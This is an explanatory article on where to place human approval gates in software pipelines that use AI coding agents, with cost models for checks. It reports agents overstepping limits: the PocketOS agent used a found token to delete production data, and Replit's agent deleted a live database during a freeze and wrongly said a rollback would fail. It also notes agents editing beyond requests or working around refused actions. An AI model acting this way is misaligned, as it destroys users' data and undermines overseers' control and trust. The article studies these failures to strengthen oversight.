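# Human approval gates in software pipelines that use AI agents: where to place them and how trust in the agents' work develops

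## How an AI agent's work reaches users, and where a person can stop it

An AI coding agent is a program built around a large language model that does software work in many steps. It reads a project's files, runs commands, writes code and submits the result. A pipeline is the route from a request to a working system that customers use. An approval gate is a point in the pipeline where automated work stops until a person, or a reviewer acting for a person, approves it.

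Software teams have long used approval gates, such as reviewing each other's code before adopting it and signing off new versions before release. With agents, the person approving the work usually hasn't done it and often hasn't watched it being done. Checking everything an agent does would use up most of the time it saves, so an approval rests partly on confidence in the agent. The more closely that confidence matches the quality of the agent's work, the more useful the approval is.

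### One change, from request to live system

Take an online shop that keeps its customers' details in a database. A developer there types a request to an agent: add an optional phone number to each customer record, and let customers edit it on their account page. The shop runs two copies of its system, a test copy that only staff use ("staging") and the live one ("production"). A settings file on the developer's computer determines which of the two databases a command will reach. The change then travels like this:

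1. The agent reads the project's files and drafts a plan: a new column in the customer table, a new box on the account page, a test for each. At **plan approval** the developer accepts the plan or sends it back.
2. The agent runs commands, for instance to start the test database and list its tables. Before some of them it stops for **action permission**, and the developer allows or refuses that one step.
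3. The agent edits the code. Its edits include a migration, which is a short script that alters the structure of a database.
4. The agent packages the edits as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the whole team shares.
5. Automated tests run on the pull request.
6. At **merge review** a second developer reads the proposed change and either merges it into the shared code or asks for corrections.
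7. At **release approval** someone lets the merged code go to production. The migration runs on the real customer table, and customers see the new box.

Action permission can come up dozens of times in one task, while the other three gates usually come up once each. Few jobs need all four. Some teams deploy merged code automatically, which makes merge review the last gate, and a small job may not need a plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning when requirements are unclear or for high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes.

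### What a person sees at each gate, and what can still be undone

At plan approval, the developer reads a proposal in ordinary prose. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent can read files and run exploratory commands but normally cannot edit the source until the user accepts the plan. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Misunderstandings take the least work to correct at this stage. If the agent proposes making a phone number compulsory when no existing customer has one on file, the developer can delete a line of the plan instead of rewriting code. The agent may still depart from the plan after it is accepted. Accepting a plan can also affect how much a person sees later, because Claude Code's approval menu lets the user choose between continuing in an automatic mode and approving each edit by hand.

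With action permission, the person sees something much narrower, often a single command. A command that resets a database can be routine or disastrous depending on which database the settings file points to, which the command may not show. To guard against this, Prisma's widely used database tool refuses when an AI agent tries to run a forced reset. The agent must then explain the action, warn that it irreversibly destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and get the user's explicit consent.

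Configuration determines which actions trigger a prompt. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for its agent Codex, distinguishes two controls. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask before crossing that boundary. Under the usual settings, routine commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt. The reviewer may also be software. By default, Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

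Whether a command can be undone depends on what it changed. Claude Code can rewind file edits the agent made directly, but Anthropic warns that this does not cover files changed by shell commands. A command's effects on another company's server can be reversed only if that company has built a way to reverse them.

The merge reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines that the pull request adds and removes, usually next to a description and the test results. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer's approval of a pull request from Copilot, the company's agent, does not satisfy a repository's approval requirement, and another reviewer must approve it as well. By default, automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests, including some of the automated checks, wait until a person clicks a button, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. According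 to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can also let Copilot give an approval that counts towards the requirement, though this option is off by default.

A rejected pull request leaves the shared code unchanged. After a merge, the team can still reverse the change with another pull request, because the code's history keeps every earlier version. Customers don't use the new code until it is released.

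A person approving a release mostly considers its circumstances, including which version is going where, whether the tests passed, and perhaps the timing. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes typical controls for this gate. A team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, one of whom must approve the deployment, and can bar whoever started it from approving it. The deployment job cannot access production secrets, such as passwords, until the deployment is approved, so it cannot log in to production before then. Administrators can bypass these controls unless the team has turned that option off.

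After release, the team can put the old code back within minutes, but data is harder to recover. If the migration deleted an old column to tidy up the customer table, putting the old code back won't restore the column's contents, and the team will need a backup. No one can take back phone numbers that the new page has already shown to the wrong people.

### Why a harmful command may leave no trace in the code

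In April 2026 Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, described how an AI agent had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent had been working on a routine task in staging, 6abc reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a single instruction to delete a storage volume. Railway's system carried out the instruction at once, as it would have for any authenticated request.

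None of the gates on code changes prevented the deletion. A plan probably wouldn't have listed it, since nobody had asked for it; according to Abdelwahab, the agent deleted the data as a step towards fixing something unrelated. A merge reviewer wouldn't have seen the deletion in any diff. Release approval covers new code going into production, and this command didn't go through a release. A prompt before that one action, a sandbox that blocked the network request, or a token with narrower permissions than the account-wide one on the disk could have stopped it. Railway recovered the data and has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made this way.

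The same thing could happen to the shop while the agent adds the phone number field. The migration fails with an error, and the agent runs a reset to clear it. Because the settings file points to the production database, the reset deletes the shop's customer records. The agent then writes a correct migration, the tests pass, and the pull request contains only one new column and one new box. The reviewer rightly approves the code, which shows no sign of the deletion. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions a similar incident, in which an agent went from a warning about a database's structure to deleting 87 tables.

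*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's code and its actions as two separate things to check. Running a command can do harm, and so can reading a file, if the file holds secrets that the agent then passes on. A harmless action can also save code that does harm later. Suppose a new account page lets any logged-in customer see another's phone number by altering the web address. Saving that page to the developer's disk hurts nobody, so a permission prompt for it gives the developer little reason to refuse. The harm begins when the page is released, and a person has the best chance of foreseeing it during merge review.

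### Stopping, watching and checking afterwards

Approval is one of several ways to oversee an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) distinguishes setting limits before a task begins, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its output afterwards.

In practice, these checks differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At a gate, the work waits, so if the developer goes to lunch with a prompt on the screen, the migration does not run and the agent sits idle. When a developer is watching the agent instead, the work continues unless the developer notices a problem and interrupts in time. Watching suits slow mistakes, such as an agent that has begun rewriting the wrong page, but nine seconds is very little time to read a command, understand what it will do and reach for the keyboard. Checking afterwards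 cannot prevent anything, so it works best where the work is easy to undo. Merge review is a gate for the shared code, but a check after the fact for everything the agent has already done on the developer's machine.

A limit set beforehand can be a standing rule that allows, forbids or requires approval for a whole class of actions. The shop might, for example, forbid every command that touches the production database. Nobody has to pay attention when such a ban applies, but someone must have foreseen the danger.

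*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise steer it.

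### Trust, reliance and the two ways a gate can fail

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The shop's developer trusts the agent, for example, when they expect its migration to be correct. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's work without checking it, as when the developer merges the migration unread. Either can occur without the other. A developer who trusts the agent may still read every line because company policy requires it, and a developer with doubts may merge the work unread to finish for the day.

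Overreliance means relying on an agent more than its actual performance justifies. For example, a developer is overrelying on an agent if one in five of its migrations contains a serious mistake and the developer merges them all unread. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's performance, so the developer expects less of the next migration after two faulty ones and more after a long run of sound ones. Trust can also be too low, and then the developer rewrites correct code by hand.

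Two rates measure how well a gate separates good work from bad. Suppose that 220 of the agent's pull requests reach merge review at the shop in a year, of which 20 have a serious fault and 200 are acceptable. The catch rate is the share of the faulty ones that the gate stops, so if reviewers stop 15 of the 20, it is 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of the acceptable ones that the gate stops, so if reviewers send back 10 of the 200, it is 5%. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, because a reviewer can reject everything to catch every fault or approve everything to avoid false alarms.

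Any of the five faulty changes that got through might expose customers' phone numbers. The catch rate counts only what reaches the gate. A database deletion that bypasses merge review doesn't lower it, so a team with excellent reviewers can still lose its data.

Sending back the ten acceptable changes is also a failure. The developer has to defend or redo sound work, customers wait longer for the new box, and the reviewers have less attention for faulty changes. Even when a gate approves good work, it delays that work, and delay creates pressure to remove the gate. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) cites slower feedback on whether tests pass as the reason for a setting that lets administrators remove the click required before automated workflows run. Automated reviewers also raise false alarms. Anthropic says that repeated blocks by Claude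 Code's reviewing model usually mean the model lacks information about the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the person if the session is interactive.

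## Choosing which steps need a person's approval

It is safer to list everything the agent can do and then decide which actions need a gate. If every action has one, the team will soon be unable to give each approval enough attention, and if there is only one gate, the damage may come from an action it doesn't cover. The shop's developer expects the agent to edit a page and write a migration, but it may also be able to install packages, read every file in the developer's home folder and send requests to any server on the internet. To find these less obvious actions, the team can check the agent's settings, the passwords and tokens stored on the machine, and the systems those passwords and tokens give access to.

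### A procedure for sorting the agent's actions

For each action on the list, the team answers four questions:

1. How much harm would a mistake do?
2. Could the team undo it, how long would that take, and has anyone tried?
3. Who else would feel the effects?
4. Did the developer's request cover it?

The team uses the answers to choose one of four treatments for each action. An action can run freely if a mistake would do little harm and stay on the developer's machine. The team can check the action later if a mistake would matter but could do no harm before the check. The action needs approval if a mistake would be serious or affect other people, and the agent sometimes needs the action for its work. The team forbids the action if a mistake would be serious and the agent never needs it. If the request didn't cover an action, the team chooses a stricter treatment than it otherwise would.

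The approver also has to be able to make a sensible decision. If they can't tell from the approval prompt whether a command is safe, the team should improve the prompt or remove the agent's ability to run the command.

Here is how the shop might sort ten actions for the phone number task:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the team undo it? | Who else is affected | Covered by the request? | Treatment |
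|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's source code | Very small | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes | Run freely |
| Run the tests on a throwaway database | Very small | Yes, in seconds | Nobody | Yes | Run freely |
| Edit the account page and write the migration | Small until release | Yes, from the version history | Nobody until the merge | Yes | Check later, at merge review |
| Edit another project in the same folder | Moderate | Yes, if someone notices | Another team | No | Approval |
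| Install an outside package | Large if the package is malicious | Only partly | Everyone who runs the code | Not explicitly | Approval |
| Reset the staging database | Hours of lost work | Only from a recent copy | Colleagues who are testing | No | Approval |
| Merge the pull request | Moderate | Yes, with another pull request | The whole team | Yes | Approval by a second developer |
| Release the change, which runs the migration on live data | Very large | The code, yes; the data, only from a backup | Every customer | Yes | Approval by whoever owns the release |
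| Read stored passwords and access tokens | Very large | Only by replacing them all | The company and its customers | No | Forbid |
| Run its own commands on the production database | Very large | Only from a backup | Every customer | No | Forbid |

The release can change the production database once it is approved, but the agent may not run its own commands on that database. A second developer reads the migration before it reaches production, and the release system holds the password, so the agent never needs it.

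Deciding whether the reset needs approval is harder. Its target depends on the settings file, so a standing rule that matches the command's text would treat an inconvenient reset and a disastrous one the same way. The shop can give the agent a login that works only on the staging database, so that a reset aimed at any other database fails even if someone approved it.

Other teams would fill in the table differently. If the shop copied its staging database every hour and nobody else used it, a reset could run without approval. OpenAI uses a similar mix of criteria for the automated reviewer in Codex. According to *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy allows. High-risk actions also require sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical ones outright.

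### What developers weigh when an agent asks

Developers make similar judgements whenever a permission prompt appears. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. More than four in five were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment, or when the access had clear bounds. Deleting files made 69.2% less willing, and a request that didn't fit the task made 67.3% less willing.

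Sensitive data was completely off limits for 61.7% of respondents, and 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives control of the whole computer. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether.

These answers describe how people would judge a request they had read, but fewer than half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully. 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, who reported their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because a person who keeps clicking "allow" may just be tired or in a hurry.

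These practitioners consider both the type of action and whether they can recover from it. Restoring a deleted file from version history takes a few seconds, while restoring a deleted column of customer data may take a day and require a backup. When an agent asks to delete something, one interviewee asks it why and prefers to do any justified deletion by hand. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether the user can roll the action back and how, with stronger warnings when they can't. At the shop, a prompt for a staging reset could give the time of the last copy so that the developer doesn't have to know it already or guess.

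An agent can also stay within its permissions and do more than the user wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another sometimes found extra files and an edited README after granting full permission. A sandbox wouldn't have prevented these changes, because it checks only where the agent is working, not what the user intended. The user can narrow the permission to fit the task, for instance by giving the agent access to only one project's folder. Otherwise, someone who knows what was requested has to review the changes.

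An interviewee who was debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits that had prompted the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. If the shop's developer refuses a reset because colleagues need the staging data, the agent might still empty the tables one at a time. Giving the agent a login without permission to delete would prevent both.

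### Early gates and late gates

Changing course is easier early in the pipeline, and people do object when asked to approve plans. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for permission to take an action. But plan approval is less useful when people don't read the plans carefully. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with 10 practitioners about how they review agents' plans. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or skipping the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or meant to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Another skipped a section and estimated that reading it would have saved them 30 minutes during deployment.

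Careful reading doesn't catch everything either. One interviewee described a plan that depended on an impossible network connection. The constraint was documented deep in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't seen it.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, to direct a reader's limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter. The agent must write its plan in a fixed structure. For each assumption, it gives the file or source that supports it, a later check that will test it, or what follows if it is false. Waypoint highlights decisions that depart from the request or the project's conventions, shows the alternatives the agent rejected, and collapses details that only the agent needs. Each phase ends with pass-or-fail criteria, some that the agent checks by running a test and some that a person judges.

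The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, and send the plan back for revision. Coding starts only when the developer explicitly accepts the plan. Assumptions the developer leaves alone count as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this because they feared people would simply click through a separate confirmation for each assumption.

In a test of Waypoint, 16 participants, mostly working developers, each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary mode. There were 21 revision rounds in each condition, but participants asked for different things. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests or evidence, compared with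 6 in the ordinary mode, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7. They made fewer requests about the plan's presentation, 7 compared with 12.

Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 chose Waypoint as giving them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. Their confidence rose without a measured gain in understanding, though such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a modest gain.

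The confidence may have had other grounds. Agents implemented all 32 accepted plans without human intervention, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. Felder and colleagues also found that the agents followed 31 of the 33 specific commitments that participants had added to the Waypoint plans during review, and 11 of the 18 added to the ordinary plans. Most of those missed in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or step-by-step delivery. The two sets of commitments differed in kind as well as number, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gap Waypoint caused.

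In one ordinary run, the agent finished the server side and passed all of those tests, but left out the web and mobile changes in the plan the developer had accepted. A reviewer comparing the finished code with the plan would have had a good chance of noticing, so an accepted plan is also useful at merge review. Waypoint keeps a record of the evidence for each criterion, but the agent writes that record itself, and 49 of the 210 criteria were left for a person to judge.

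The Waypoint runs also took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 each, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 in the faster mode. One participant would use Waypoint for a new feature but go back to the faster mode for a small bug fix, which seems sensible.

A person approving a release can see the finished version and its test results, but by then the team has accepted the plan and merged the code, so a refusal throws away or delays finished work. An approver from outside the team may also know too little about the change to object to anything specific.

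DORA, a research programme at Google, studied approvals of this kind before coding agents existed. Its 2019 *State of DevOps Report* found that requiring approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team, hurt software delivery. It found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. The data supported the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which fail more often. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also found these boards largely ineffective as a control, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

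DORA recommends peer review during development, backed by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for changes flagged as high-risk. It also warns against adding approvals in response to production failures. All this evidence concerns approvers distant from the work and code that people wrote, so it gives little reason to reject a release gate where the approver is a developer who knows the migration and when it will run.

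DORA's newer work deals with AI, and its concern has shifted towards the amount of code. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. According to the summary of the findings in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI predicts a temporary dip in productivity for most organisations. InfoQ (2026) lists the causes as the learning curve, the "verification tax" of reviewing AI-generated code, and the need to adapt testing and change approval to the larger volume of code.

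If agents triple the number of changes, a board that meets once a week must spend less time on each or let the queue grow. A growing queue leads back to the large batches that DORA linked to failure in 2019. Sorting changes by risk before they reach the release gate would ease some of the load. It would also leave room for the check-in before critical changes that 65% of surveyed developers said they would like.

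### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but the freeze didn't stop the agent's commands from running.

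Action permission was the missing gate. A prompt before the destructive command would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, provided it made clear which database the command would affect. Limiting access would have been more dependable, because an agent doing development work didn't need to reach the production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that what happened "should never be possible" and announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised a planning-only mode, which would suit people who want to discuss changes but wouldn't protect anyone once the agent starts work.

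Lemkin recovered the data after the agent had wrongly told him that a rollback wouldn't work. An agent's answer is therefore a poor basis for judging whether an action can be reversed. A team can test this itself by restoring a copy before anything goes wrong.

At PocketOS, a car rental software company, the agent found mismatched credentials while working in staging and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane didn't know it could also delete production data. Both PocketOS and Cursor, which makes the coding tool, had given the agent written rules against destructive actions.

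Again, nobody got the chance to refuse. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to a person's phone. That would at least have paused the deletion, but the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who believed the agent was working in staging could well have approved it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but a hurried person could easily have made the same guess.

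Narrower access would have helped more, but Crane and the hosting company, Railway, disagree about what was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which to pick. A token confined to staging would have made the agent's guess correct. However, these types limit where a token works, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete production volumes. If so, the safe course was to keep it where the agent couldn't read it.

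Railway's ordinary backups were on the same volume as the data and seemed to be lost with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of the bookings. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the company restored the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion. A team using the rating table should therefore count an action as reversible only if it knows how to reverse it and can do so before customers suffer.

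Neither case is a reason to remove approval gates. The shop must eventually run its migration on live data, and access limits can't show whether the migration is correct. But when an agent doesn't need a resource, removing its access protects that resource even if the approver is tired or misreads the prompt.

### Two ways to make a gate hold

Written rules failed in both incidents because nothing enforced them. OpenAI relies on technical boundaries when its own staff use Codex. The agent works without interruption inside a sandbox, but any action that would reach outside it needs approval (OpenAI, 2026). An automated reviewer handles many of these requests, approving low-risk ones and stopping on riskier ones. When a request reaches the user, they can approve it once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

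Codex has a separate policy for network access. It can reach expected addresses, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Under such a policy, the PocketOS agent would have needed approval for its request to Railway unless Railway's address was already permitted.

OpenAI allows some common commands to run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that only read pull requests or inspect running systems. It can also block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators set the main requirements, and users can't override them. The company logs prompts, approval decisions and the results of actions so that its security team can check later what an agent did and why. Together, these measures cover all four treatments in the shop's table. OpenAI gives no figures on how often they have stopped something harmful, so the example shows how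 the method can be applied but isn't evidence that it works.

Anthropic describes another arrangement, for companies whose rules require a named person to approve changes. Its example is an insurer's customer portal. Before Claude Code can release a version, a script checks its destination. The script allows releases to the development system. For staging, it prompts the person running the session to confirm, unless the release comes from the automated pipeline after a merge, in which case the approved merge counts as approval. For production, it looks up the change ticket in the company's own records and blocks the release unless the release manager has approved that exact version.

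The person at the keyboard may not have the authority to decide about production, so the script relies on a ticket, even though asking that person would have been simpler. Each ticket covers one version, so the agent can't get approval for one piece of code and release another. When the script blocks a release, it returns the reason and how to get approval, which the agent can pass on. If the script can't start or times out, Claude Code blocks the release.

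Where the company keeps the script matters as much as what the script checks, because engineers can switch off a script in a project's own settings but not one in settings that the company's administrators manage. Even then, they may find ways around it on a device that the company doesn't control.

Anthropic also points out that the gate works only if the agent can't write to the ticket records that the script reads. Another gap is that the script identifies each system by a label, so someone could give the production server the development server's label and release to it without a ticket. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket too. This would also catch a request that bypasses the script, as the PocketOS agent's request bypassed Railway's dashboard.

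## Calculating whether a check is worth its cost, and how often to stop

The shop's table requires approval for five kinds of action because a mistake in any of them could be serious or affect other people. Whether an approval is worth having also depends on how often the agent gets the action wrong, how often the approver notices the mistake, and how much time the approval takes.

### The rule for a single gate

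Suppose an action is bad with probability b, and a bad action costs L dollars. Without a gate, the expected loss is b × L per action. A gate with catch rate c stops that share of the bad actions, so the expected loss falls to b × (1 − c) × L. The gate saves the difference, b × c × L, and it pays when the saving exceeds what the gate costs:

b × c × L > r + d + (1 − b) × f × F

Here r is the cost of reviewing one action, and d is the cost of pausing the work during the review. The last term covers false alarms, where f is the false alarm rate and F is the cost of stopping an acceptable action.

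In this invented example, one action in 1,000 is bad, a bad action costs the shop $10,000, and a review takes 90 seconds of a developer's time, worth $1.50. The example leaves out the costs of delay and false alarms for now. Without a gate, the expected loss is $10 per action. The table uses three catch rates from a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026): about 5% for people who had already seen 50 or more prompts, 13.6% for people overall, and 89% for an automated reviewer.

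| Catch rate | Expected loss prevented per action | Result after a $1.50 review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.50 | Loses $1.00 |
| 13.6% | $1.36 | Loses $0.14 |
| 89% | $8.90 | Gains $7.40 |

The agent, the action and the possible damage are the same in every row, so only the reviewer determines whether this gate makes or loses money. The gate breaks even at a catch rate of 15%. If the reviewer also stops one acceptable action in 50, at $20 each time, the gate costs about $0.40 more per action and the break-even rate rises to 19%.

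The review cost and the catch rate have to describe the same behaviour. A developer who clicks "allow" after three seconds has spent about five cents of working time, which on paper even a 5% catch rate would justify. A team will undervalue the gate if it combines the cost of a careful reading with the catch rate of a reflexive click, and overvalue it if it does the reverse.

The loss, L, should include only damage that nothing else would have prevented. If merge review would later stop three quarters of the mistakes, catching one at plan approval saves, on average, a quarter of the loss plus some rework. If the team can restore a deleted table from a copy, L is the cost of the restoration and the interruption.

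*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking figures that software has read from documents. Review is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. In the shop's case, a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate lowers the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0864%, a drop of 0.0136 percentage points. The cost divided by the loss is 0.015%, so the review is not quite worth its cost. The rule treats the chance of error that remains after review as fixed. If that chance or the cost of review is high enough, review is not worthwhile however poor the software is.

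The amount of human review a deployment needs can depend on how reliable the reviewers are assumed to be. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how much human review a company's agents would need to reach a given level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person.

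### How time and attention affect the catch rate

A reviewer can usually catch more by looking for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up a defect. In this model, checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below a threshold, which is the average time needed to find a defect divided by the extra time an escaped defect takes to deal with, compared with repairing one that was caught. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and dealing with one that escapes takes 600, the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

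Above the threshold, a higher error rate justifies a longer check, but checking time does not rise in proportion to the error rate. With these figures, a tenfold rise in the error rate justifies about 11.5 more minutes of checking. A worker who follows this rule lets defects through at a rate of 0.85% whether the agent errs 5% or 30% of the time. A better agent therefore saves the worker time but does not improve the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold.

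All this assumes that the worker knows the agent's error rate. Overestimating the agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. If an agent errs more than about 8.5% of the time and the worker believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but dealing with the extra defects makes the task take 33.5 minutes longer overall. Believing the agent is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about 7 minutes.

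Lijo tested the prediction about overconfidence on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When told that the drafting model made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may not respond to a stated error rate so mechanically.

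The single-gate rule also leaves out the reviewer's other work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that reviewers tire, and in its model, sending a reviewer more actions past a certain point makes the system less safe. If new prompts for routine commands lowered a developer's catch rate on database commands from 13.6% to 5%, they would cost the shop $0.86 for every database command the developer reviews, on top of the time spent reviewing the new prompts.

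For people who supervise several agents, *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) recommends coordinating the agents' questions centrally and weighing each question's value against the attention it uses. A team could do the same with approval prompts by including in r each prompt's effect on other reviews.

### Where to stop in a sequence of steps

In a task with many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this in a formula for the share of actions to review. If errors spread through later unreviewed actions, some review has a lower total cost than none, even when the expected harm from one unreviewed action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the book's low-stakes example, the best policy reviews about a fifth of the actions, but the formula doesn't show which ones to choose.

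Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where the checks should go. They began by watching eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people dealt with errors in the same order:

1. **Confirm:** they looked at the result to see whether it was right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one.
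3. **Correct:** they told the agent what to change.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight disliked being able to confirm only at the end. One also said that having to check every step would be worse than doing the task by hand.

Zhou and colleagues turn this pattern into a recurrence, a formula that works out the time for a long stretch of the task from the times for shorter ones. They allow every cost to vary from step to step. With constant costs, the recurrence is:

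T(i, j) = A + S(i, j) × V(j) + the sum, for m from i + 1 to j, of E(i, m) × ( (m − i) × D + K + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1) )

The symbols mean:

- **i** is the last step the person has confirmed, **j** is the step after which they check next, and **N** is the last step of the task.
- **T(i, j)** is the expected user time from step i to a correct finish, including waiting for repairs.
- **A** is the time to confirm the result at a check.
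- **D** is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis.
- **K** is the time to tell the agent how to correct a mistake.
- **R** is the time the agent takes to redo one step.
- **S(i, j)** is the probability that every step after i, up to and including j, is right. It is the product of those steps' success rates.
- **m** is the first wrong step.
- **E(i, m)** is the probability that the first mistake after step i is at step m. It is the product of the success rates of the steps between them, multiplied by the failure rate of step m.
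- **V(j)** is the lowest value of T(j, k) over every possible next check k. V(N) is zero because the task is finished.

Every check takes time A. If the work is right, the person continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, they inspect m − i steps, explain the correction, and wait for the agent to redo steps m to j. They then continue from step m − 1, the last one known to be right, because the redone steps can fail again. The recurrence leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step because that takes the same time under any schedule.

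The calculation runs backwards because there is always a check after the last step. From step N − 1, that final check is the only option. From step N − 2, the program compares checking after step N − 1 with checking at the end, using the value it has just found for step N − 1. It records the cheaper option and moves back another step. When it reaches the start, the recorded choices give the schedule, beginning with the best first check, then the best check after that one, and so on.

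An error in the first step after a check sends the person back to step i, so V(i) appears on both sides of the equation and has to be solved for algebraically. The correction time K can be dropped when choosing a schedule, because every mistake needs correcting no matter when the person finds it.

### A two-step example

Set every remaining time cost to 1 and let each step succeed 85% of the time. After step 1, only the final check remains. It costs 1 unit, and 15% of the time the person also inspects a step, waits for the agent to redo it and checks again:

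V(1) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.53

If the person checks both steps, the first check leads on to V(1) when step 1 is right and back to the start when it is wrong:

V(0) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(0)), which gives V(0) = 3.06

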